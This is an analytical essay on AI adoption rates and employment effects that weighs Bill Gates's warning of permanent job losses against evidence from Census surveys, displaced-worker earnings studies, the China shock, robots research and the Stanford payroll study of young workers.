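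The wording of the survey question matters nearly as much. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Allen's growth figures imply that just under 10 per cent did in September 2025. The bureau now asks about use in any business function, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026). Manufacturing's adoption rate was about two and a half times as high under the new question as under the old one, which suggests that many factories use AI in the office but few use it on the production line.

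*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture, using Census Bureau answers from about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and early 2026. Eighteen per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by employment. Among the users, 57 per cent had it in three functions or fewer, usually sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Two-thirds used it only to help with tasks that people still did. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a few.

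Very few firms had changed their staffing because of AI. The paper, as quoted by a16z, reports that 2.3 per cent of AI-using firms had increased headcount and 2.0 per cent had reduced it. If 18 per cent of firms use AI, about one in 280 of all firms has cut jobs because of it.

Optimists quote these numbers more often than the same paper's finding that firms that used AI in more functions, and spent more on changing their operations for it, were more likely to have cut staff. After accounting for these two factors, the economists found no significant link between staff cuts and the number of tasks individual workers used AI for. They did not show that reorganising around AI caused the cuts. If it did, headcounts have barely changed mainly because few firms have reorganised yet. Only about 10 per cent of the firms contacted answered the survey, so those that did may not be typical.

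By early May 2026 the national rate had reached 19.8 per cent, with nearly 40 per cent in the information sector and about 14 per cent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. If firms followed the same kind of S-curve from 18 per cent at the end of 2025, half would use AI by about 2030 and nine in ten by about 2036. Two readings four months apart are weak evidence for a ten-year projection, and adoption may level off well before it reaches every firm. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most businesses that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to what they do. Some of them are surely wrong, as many shopkeepers were about the internet, but they won't spend money on AI until somebody shows them how it applies to their work.

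### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" makes the best case that AI will take decades to transform work. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn those methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations change to make good use of them. Progress can be very fast at the first stage and slow at the last.

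The last stage is slow partly because some information comes only from use. A laboratory test cannot show a hospital how its nurses will respond to an AI alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Where errors have serious consequences, organisations therefore expand their use of AI in steps and wait for results after each one. Laws, insurance and professional rules also change slowly.

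These limits lie outside the AI, so a more capable model doesn't automatically remove them. Gates's reasons don't address them, since most concern how easily people can start using AI.

The best reply on Gates's side is that companies could bring in AI more as they bring in a new colleague than as they install a new machine. They give a new bookkeeper a login, some old files and a supervisor, and within weeks she is doing useful work. An AI system that could join in the same way might spread as fast as companies can hire, because nobody would have to redesign the business first. This is probably what Gates means when he says that AI can watch the training video. But managers would need to trust the AI about as much as a competent recruit, and the tests of real work described earlier suggest that current models are not yet that reliable in most jobs.

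Bryson's objection is broader. She cites a talk by Svetlana Rujin of the European Central Bank on whether generative AI is really a break from the internet, or the internet from the telegraph, and writes that "there's no evidence so far it is". The remark is one line in what she called a very quick response, and it reports someone else's unfinished research. It fairly describes the economic data, since a very successful internet product could have caused everything seen in them so far. But most firms have hardly begun to use AI, so the data would look much the same whether or not it was a break with the past. Continuity with the internet also supports Gates's argument about speed, because AI spreads over an existing network that took decades to build.

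### The example of programmers

Programmers offer the best early test of how much organisational limits slow the spread of AI. Their work is already digital, they need no licence to change how they do it, and automated tests catch many mistakes. Around 80 per cent of them use AI. If organisational limits slow its spread even in programming, they will probably slow it more in hospitals and law firms.

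a16z reported that programmers are submitting far more code than before and that the number of new apps reaching the app store rose about 60 per cent in a year. The increase in apps suggests that finished products are changing quickly too, though one person can build a simple app in a weekend without a colleague's approval, and the count doesn't show whether anybody uses the new apps.

Inside a company, a release usually involves more people. Somebody decides what to build, other programmers review the code, and somebody else tests it with customers. If AI speeds up only the coding, finished code will pile up waiting for review and testing.

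A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose coding is a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes only that part three times as fast. Compared with before, the same staff can then produce

releases = 1 / (1 − s + s / 3)

If coding is 40 per cent of the work, releases rise by 36 per cent. Even if coding took no time, they would rise by only 67 per cent, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

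Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that AI writes code extremely fast and still expect customers to notice a much smaller change. Gates would presumably expect AI to take over reviewing and testing next, which would also shrink the remaining 60 per cent of the work in this example.

### Whether competition forces firms to adopt

Gates believes that competition will speed up adoption even among reluctant firms. Suppose two bookkeeping firms each charge clients $100 a month, and serving a client costs them $90. One adopts AI, which lowers its cost to $60, and cuts its price to $80. The other would lose $10 a month on every client if it matched that price, and would lose the clients if it didn't. So it adopts AI too, even if its owner would rather not, and charges $70 to win them back. The first firm then matches that price. Both firms again earn $10 a month per client, and clients pay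 $30 less than they did at the start.

For this to happen, the savings have to be real, the first firm has to cut its price rather than keep the savings as profit, and clients have to be willing to switch firms. The evidence on AI so far is indirect. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly were also doing better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to experiment.

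*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched AI spending to staffing records at 21,559 American firms. The heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10 per cent after adopting AI, while light spenders saw no significant change. Two of the three authors work for Ramp, the payments company whose customers' spending they studied. In *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Ramp reports that the extra hiring began only 6 to 12 months after adoption and attributes the delay to a learning curve.

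Growth among firms that use AI may not contradict Gates, because the same growth would appear early in a price war, when the first firms to adopt take customers from the rest. Telling the difference requires looking at their rivals. *Competing with Robots*, a 2020 study of French manufacturers by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, did this for industrial robots. Only 598 of the 55,390 firms in the sample bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Those firms hired more people, but their competitors lost more jobs than the robot users gained. No study has yet shown the same for AI, and Ramp's figures don't cover what happened to competitors.

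Factory owners in 1900 also faced rivals with electric motors and cheaper goods, yet electrification took another thirty years. New plants electrified first, which supports Gates's prediction that start-ups will adopt AI if established companies hold back. But American firms less than a year old employ only about 2 per cent of private-sector workers. Governments, which employ about one in seven American workers, have no rivals to undercut them. A dentist with the only practice in town can also ignore a cheaper one thirty miles away as long as patients are unwilling to drive that far.

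## Whether the lost jobs would come back

Slow adoption can delay job losses, but Gates says many of them will be permanent, unlike those of the Great Depression. He writes that US unemployment peaked at about 25 per cent in 1933 and stayed in double digits for much of the next decade, but eventually fell.

### The Depression as a comparison

Economists call unemployment cyclical if weak demand causes it, and structural if it persists because the available jobs no longer match the people looking for work. Suppose a dental practice lays off its receptionist because patients short of money are putting off treatment. When the economy recovers, the patients return and the practice needs a receptionist again. But if the practice lays her off because an AI assistant now handles the bookings, the assistant can handle the returning patients' bookings too. She is then structurally unemployed unless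 another employer wants her skills.

The Depression was mostly cyclical. Between 1930 and 1933 about 9,000 American banks failed and the money supply shrank by roughly a third. Customers bought less, so companies hired fewer people. Unemployment fell to about 14 per cent by 1937, then jumped to 19 per cent the next year after the government reduced its deficit and the Federal Reserve tightened credit. It dropped below 5 per cent in 1942, when the country was at war. These figures count people on federal work-relief schemes as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby later counted those people as employed and got about 9 per cent for 1937, so the recovery was probably faster than Gates suggests.

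Bryson objects that Gates leaves out the cause of the Depression, which was financial policy, not technological change. She is right about the cause, but it strengthens his contrast. He uses the Depression as an example of job losses that ended, largely because governments could reverse the policies behind them. A central bank can't make a receptionist cheaper than software by cutting interest rates. Her objection is stronger against his use of the 25 per cent figure. A banking collapse doesn't indicate how many jobs AI will eliminate, so the figure shows only how high unemployment can get.

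A better reason to doubt Gates here is that people have often mistaken cyclical unemployment for structural unemployment. In the 1930s, a popular movement called Technocracy blamed machines for the lack of work. After the financial crisis of 2008, some economists argued that many of the unemployed had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places, but the unemployment rate fell from 10 per cent in late 2009 to 3.5 per cent in late 2019.

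### Three meanings of "forever"

Jobs can disappear forever in three senses. An occupation can shrink and never recover. The people who lost the jobs may never regain their old earnings, even if they find other work. Or employment across the whole economy can settle at a lower level.

Occupations often shrink permanently, though few disappear completely. American coal mines employed about 860,000 people in 1923 and about 45,000 a century later. Few people expect those jobs to come back, but their loss did not cause permanent mass unemployment. If Gates meant only that AI will permanently reduce the number of jobs in some occupations, such as paralegal work, he was describing a kind of job loss that has happened before.

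Gates's forecast that total employment will shrink is harder to support than his case for a stronger safety net, which requires only that the people who lose their jobs suffer lasting harm. The evidence for lasting harm is much better than the evidence for a permanent fall in total employment.

### What job loss does to earnings

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed workers in Pennsylvania through the recession of the early 1980s. They used employers' tax records of each worker's quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986. Everyone in the sample had worked for the same firm for at least six years, and most of those who left were in their thirties or forties. To separate layoffs from resignations and sackings, the economists focused on firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 per cent from its late-1970s peak. They compared the leavers' pay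 with that of similar workers who had kept their jobs.

Six years after leaving, these workers earned 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise, and their pay had hardly recovered since the third year. Most of them had jobs, so the loss came mainly from lower pay. Former factory workers who found another job in manufacturing lost about a fifth of their earnings, while those who left manufacturing lost 38 per cent. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller if the whole state's labour market had been as healthy as Philadelphia's.

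These figures leave out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania. Some of them had retired, moved away or become self-employed, but others had failed to find work, so the worst cases are missing.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found similar losses nationally, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It covered men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost their jobs when it cut at least 30 per cent of its staff. Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25 per cent less in the first year than comparable men who kept theirs. For men who lost their jobs in a recession, the gap was 39 per cent. Ten to 20 years later, it was still about 10 per cent for the first group and 15 to 20 per cent for the second. More recent research on Washington State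 during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 put the earnings loss at 16 per cent after five years.

Davis and von Wachter also added up the losses over 20 years, reducing each future year's loss by 5 per cent a year because money is worth less the later it arrives. The total was 1.4 years' pay if unemployment was below 6 per cent when the man lost his job, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8 per cent. This matters for AI because the damage grows faster than the number of layoffs. A million such men who lose their jobs while unemployment is low lose 1.4 million years' pay between them, while two million who lose their jobs in a slump lose 5.6 million, four times as much.

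Both studies probably overstate the typical cost of losing a job. They compare people who lost their jobs with people who stayed in work at the same firm, although some people in the comparison group would normally have quit or lost their jobs too. The studies also concentrate on long-serving workers and big layoffs. Davis and von Wachter point out that American employers lay off about nine million people every quarter, many of whom, perhaps most, suffer little financial hardship. In Pennsylvania, workers who left healthier firms regained their expected earnings within three to five years.

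However, AI may cause the more damaging kind of job loss, in which workers have to change occupation. Huckfeldt (2016), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, distinguished displaced workers who changed occupation from those who did not, and his later work found that earnings losses fell mainly on people who had to take lower-skilled work. Paralegals whose law firm goes bankrupt can apply to other firms, but if AI learns to do paralegal work, most paralegals will have to change occupation.

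### Towns that lost their factories

Chinese imports took away much of the work in many American factory towns within about a decade. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared places whose industries competed heavily with those imports to places where they did not. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the exposed places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. For every 100 manufacturing jobs that imports eliminated, about 86 fewer people had work of any kind. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults in their late twenties and thirties.

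Autor, Dorn and colleagues returned to the question in *Places versus People* (2025), using records that follow individual workers. The table shows how a place with fairly high exposure (one standard deviation more) changed after 2000 compared with less exposed places. The first three rows are percentages of the place's working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
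|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with jobs | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019, these places had more than replaced the jobs they lost, but the share of people in work stayed lower because the population had grown. Most of the new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, and paid relatively little. They went mainly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. The former factory workers mostly stayed in the area and never fully made up their lost earnings. Similarly, the women who lost their jobs as telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s had more trouble finding other work than the next generation did.

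Because this method compares places with each other, it can't show whether imports reduced employment in the country as a whole. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* does show that imports were not the only shock with lasting local effects. Coal-mining areas still had low employment rates more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980. The areas that the Great Recession hit hardest also lagged ten years after it ended, even though a financial crisis had caused the recession. Gates therefore distinguishes too sharply between temporary cyclical losses and permanent structural ones, since weak demand can also do lasting damage.

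### Robots and total employment

Imports are only a rough guide to automation because people in another country still do the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, measured the effect of industrial robots on American jobs between 1990 and 2007. Comparing areas that bought many robots with areas that bought few would be misleading if, say, the buyers were already struggling. So they estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast robots had spread in those industries in Europe.

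One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. Other areas benefited from cheaper goods, so the estimated national effect is smaller, at 0.2 points for employment and 0.42 per cent for wages. The national fall in employment is equivalent to 3.3 jobs lost per robot. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they rely on a model of trade between areas.

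MIT Sloan puts the total loss from robots at about 400,000 jobs. American employment rose by more than 25 million between 1990 and 2007, so robots slowed the growth slightly. The study is good evidence that automation can reduce employment overall, but the effect was far too small to be a precedent for what Gates predicts.

No earlier wave of automation clearly left total employment permanently lower. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that neither Keynes's 1929 warning of "technological unemployment" nor Leontief's later prediction has come true. The closest precedent is the fall in the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work, from about 97 per cent in the mid-1950s to about 89 per cent in 2024. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to technology. Over the same period, so many women entered paid work that about 81 per cent of Americans aged 25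 to 54 had jobs in 2024, close to the record set in 2000. For total employment to stay lower, AI would have to take over new tasks about as fast as people invent them.

### Car plant closures and opioid deaths

Gates also warns that high unemployment harms communities, and writes that factory closures in parts of the United States contribute to deaths from opioid overdoses. He probably has in mind a finding by Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019). *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* covers 112 counties that depended heavily on manufacturing and had a car assembly plant within commuting distance in 1999. By 2016, a local plant had closed in 29 of the counties, while the plants in the other 83 had stayed open.

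The researchers compared how death rates changed in the two groups, using a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of fixed differences between counties, such as how rural they are, and of nationwide changes, such as a rise in the supply of opioids. Before the closures, death rates in the two groups followed similar trends. Five years after the closures, the counties that lost a plant had 8.6 more opioid deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults than the researchers would have expected without them, an increase of about 85 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6 deaths). The increase was largest among white men under 35, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000.

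The 29 counties belonged to only ten local labour markets, so a few unusual places could have influenced the result. The method also can't rule out another local change that coincided with a closure. Venkataramani and colleagues did not know the occupations of the people who died, and could not tell whether the cause was losing a job or living in a town that had lost its main employer. They add that earlier research on unemployment, income and opioid deaths had mixed results. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* finds more agreement and cites a study in which a 1 per cent rise in a county's unemployment rate went with a 4.6 per cent rise in overdose deaths.

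Research on individuals supports the link between layoffs and early death. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the work histories of men in Pennsylvania to national death records. In the year after a long-serving man lost his job in a mass layoff, his risk of dying was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher.

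Gates asks readers to imagine similar pressures on white-collar and blue-collar workers "nationwide". That is a large extrapolation from ten car-making areas during an opioid epidemic. An insurance clerk in Chicago who loses her job to AI still has many other employers nearby, but that would help her less if they were all cutting clerical jobs too.

### Jobs that disappear in recessions

Gates treats cyclical and structural job losses as alternatives, but they may happen together. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, which first appeared in 2012, the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine jobs, whose tasks follow set rules, such as bookkeeping and assembly work. Although technology improved steadily from the mid-1980s, nearly all the decline in these jobs happened around the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. Routine jobs had come back after earlier recessions,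 but they did not after these three. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that if routine jobs had recovered as before, total employment would have recovered normally too.

One explanation is that managers put off unpopular changes while business is good. The owner of a dental practice might know that software could handle bookings but keep a receptionist everyone likes. In a recession the owner lets her go to save money, then buys the software when patients return. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found support for this in job advertisements. Employers in the cities that the Great Recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, kept them high until at least 2015, and invested more in equipment.

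Other economists doubt that technology explains the pattern. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out that many routine jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which always suffer badly in recessions, whether or not employers are automating. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They found that employment outside the United States did not recover more slowly after recent recessions, as it should have if technology were to blame, since those countries were using the same machines. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did not recover more slowly either.

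The finding therefore rests on three recessions in one country, and something particular to the United States may explain it. For example, American employers can lay people off more easily than most European ones. But if Jaimovich and Siu are right, AI could do little visible damage to employment for several years and then eliminate many jobs in the next recession. Economists would at first find it hard to tell those losses from ordinary cyclical ones. On Davis and von Wachter's figures, workers who lose their jobs in a recession also lose the most earnings.

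### Whether people can train for the new jobs

Gates thinks displaced workers will struggle mainly because most of the new jobs will take years to learn. If he is right, employers will have vacancies that the unemployed can't fill. But this would explain long unemployment better than permanent unemployment, because workers can retrain and students can choose to study for the new jobs. The losses become permanent only if AI can do the new jobs before enough people have learned to do them.

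The towns that lost factories to Chinese imports don't fit his explanation well. Many of the new jobs there were in shops and restaurants and did not take years to learn, but few former factory workers took them. Outdated skills also can't fully explain the losses in Pennsylvania, where even people who found a new job in their old industry earned about a fifth less than expected. They had lost something that came with long service at one firm, but Jacobson and colleagues could not identify what.

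Losing entry-level jobs could cause a separate problem, because people usually learn difficult work by doing easier work first. A law firm that gives its junior work to AI saves money now, but in ten years it may have fewer experienced lawyers. Even a temporary shortage of first jobs has lasting effects. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reviewed research on people who started work in a recession and found that their earnings took 10 to 15 years to catch up. They could catch up because hiring recovered, which may not happen if AI keeps doing the junior work.

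Retraining helps some people, but it rarely makes up for all the lost pay. In a later study of displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that a year at a community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical, mathematical and scientific courses raised earnings by much more, and other courses by little or nothing. A man whose pay has fallen from $50,000 to $37,500 would gain about $3,400 a year from an average year of study, roughly a quarter of what he lost.

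Age also affects whether retraining pays off. Suppose a 55-year-old bookkeeper's pay would fall by the same amount, and she studies full-time for two years instead of working. She gives up $75,000 in wages, then earns about $9,750 a year more than she would have without the courses. Not counting fees, she breaks even shortly before she turns 65. A 30-year-old would break even before 40, with most of her career still ahead. Both calculations assume that AI doesn't take over the new job in the meantime.

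Government retraining programmes have a mixed record. In a federal experiment that began in 2011, officials randomly assigned more than 34,000 jobseekers to different levels of help. Access to government-funded training did not raise earnings over the next 30 months, though that may be too short to judge courses that last a year or more. Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, which pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits for Americans who lose their jobs to foreign competition. He compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more each year than those who did not.

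Programmes that train people for a particular local industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes for low-wage workers and found that the programmes raised earnings by roughly 10 to 40 per cent. The organisers screened applicants for ability and motivation, worked closely with employers and helped with problems such as childcare. They also chose industries that were short of staff, which would be harder if AI were reducing hiring in many industries at once.

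## What employment data show so far

If AI were reducing hiring in many industries at once, people looking for their first job would probably be the first to notice. Gates is "especially worried about young people", as quoted in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). The only study of AI and employment that his essay links to is also about young people. He links to the November 2025 version, but the three Stanford economists who wrote it published a revision on 12 August 2026, two weeks before his essay. The revision has a larger headline figure and gives more reasons to be careful with it.

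### The payroll study Gates cites

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymous records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The paper covers firms that appeared in ADP's data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

The economists measured AI exposure mainly with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks. They ranked the occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and home health aides are in the bottom two fifths.

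Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Roughly half of that shortfall is jobs that were lost, and the rest is jobs that would have been added at the faster rate.

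Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 per cent. If companies had wanted less software or customer service, employment among older staff should have fallen too. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a company that wants to shrink without sacking anyone stops hiring beginners first.

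The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7 per cent of the sample in 2022, and 57 per cent of them had exposed jobs. The missing jobs therefore amount to less than 1 per cent of the sample's employment, too few to be noticeable in the totals.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Research on long-serving workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs therefore provides little information about this group. Their situation is closer to that of people who start their careers in a recession.

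Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. Anthropic sorts these conversations by whether the person hands a task over to the AI or gets help doing it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not where they mostly get help. The link between handing tasks over and falling employment weakened with age, and for workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where people used AI more for help. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved in the decline, although it covers only users of one company's product.

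### Why the figure went from 13 to 19 per cent

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 per cent. With data to September 2025, the figure was 16 per cent. Both came from a statistical model that adjusts for other changes at each firm. If a firm cuts all its young staff by a tenth, the cut does not affect the estimate, which measures only the difference between exposed and less exposed staff. The 19 per cent is a plain comparison of headcounts. On that measure the shortfall was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months, rather than the six points suggested by comparing 19 per cent with the original 13.

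The firm-adjusted estimate has become weaker. After the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, they reran the model with the same restrictions on firm size as in 2025. The decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (a log point is close to 1 per cent when changes are small), and the new estimate could easily be due to chance. The decline for the next fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8 and remained statistically significant. With looser restrictions, both estimates are significant, at 6.8 and 11.3. In both cases the most exposed jobs show the smaller decline, which is odd if AI is the cause.

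### Other explanations for the gap

Any of three changes other than AI could have reduced hiring in the office jobs that AI can do. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to hire beginners, because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home.

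The economists tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. For firms that have been in the data since 2018, the table shows how much further young people's employment fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
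| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the result, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. Removing technology firms or computer occupations also hardly changes the result, so over-hiring in the industry can't explain much of it.

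Education is the most serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remainder could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect graduates more, because language models are best at the book knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. This is hard to settle with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. However, employment also fell in exposed occupations where few people have degrees, such as clerical work, so a bad market for graduates can't be the whole explanation.

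Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The economists point out that the first 13 points of the fall only cancelled the boom, and that exposed jobs were back at their 2018–19 position by November 2022. The remaining 17 points were lost later, and the fall continued after interest rates had peaked.

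That is good evidence against attributing the whole decline to the aftermath of the pandemic. It doesn't show that AI caused all of the decline since November 2022, when ChatGPT was new and few businesses had done anything with it. In the notes to its monthly dashboard of these figures, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that with the fullest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier ones. The 19 per cent figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes that earlier period.

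ADP's customers also differ from American employers as a whole. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial firms, at over 20 points. In education, health care and public administration, young people's employment grew much faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones in the survey, while the payroll data showed the opposite. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explains part of this difference. Some young people who would once have joined a bank may also now work in the office of a hospital that doesn't use ADP.

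Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary for general readers, and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Based on the controls, I would guess around half, but the data don't rule out a much smaller share.

### Studies that find little change

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should make up a shrinking share of employment. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their 2026 update compares the AI years with the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. AI's early effect looks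 somewhat sharper than that of the older technologies, but there is no major break, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

So far, this counts against Gates's claim that AI will not follow the PC's slow path. But the internet years are an easy standard to match, since they fell in the calmest period for American occupations since 1880. The measure also can't detect what the payroll study found, because a company that replaces ten junior developers with ten senior ones doesn't change the mix of occupations.

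Unemployment figures also show little sign of disruption from AI. According to *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

Employers mostly report no effect from AI. According to a SIEPR report, 80 per cent of executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. Businesses in the Census Bureau's survey gave similar answers. Executives are well placed to know whom they have laid off, but they may be less reliable about jobs they never advertised.

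For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had changed how people spent their time, but they could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2 per cent. The surveys predate the AI agents that alarmed Gates in 2026, and comparing people who already have jobs reveals little about people who were not hired.

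Fairlie and Wu tested whether AI was raising unemployment among new graduates. They reasoned that summer 2026 might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI to affect this group, and that any effect should be easiest to see in June, July and August, when graduates' unemployment is especially high. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

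This is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop doesn't count toward employment in the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed either.

### Anil Gupta's reply to Gates

Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, answered Gates five days after the essay appeared. In *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job-Loss Warnings* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), he accepts that widespread job losses may come but says there is no evidence of them so far. Most of his figures come from a database of job advertisements that he helps run.

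| US job postings | Early 2018 | Late 2019 | Late 2022 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New postings | 3.7 million | 4.0 million | not given | 4.2 million |
| Share aimed at recent graduates | 8.7% | not given | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Gupta argues that if AI were eliminating entry-level openings, the share aimed at recent graduates would be falling. He expects employers to want young people because they are cheaper and have used AI at college.

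His figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that entry-level hiring has collapsed, but weaker evidence against the payroll study, because they cover all occupations together. Young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10 per cent, so a rise in advertisements for care assistants could easily outweigh a fall in those for junior programmers. Postings also rose by only 5 per cent between late 2019 and late 2025, roughly in line with employment.

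Job postings are also an imprecise measure of hiring, because a single posting can lead to many hires or none. AI may have made them a less reliable guide by making them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers who get help from AI post more jobs but have less intention of filling them. Postings can show whether employers say they want beginners, but measuring employment requires counting the people they hire.

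Gupta's data also stop at the end of 2025, and the payroll gap has widened since.

### The figures for late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent, because the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000. It has shrunk by a million in a year. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that most people who want a job have one.

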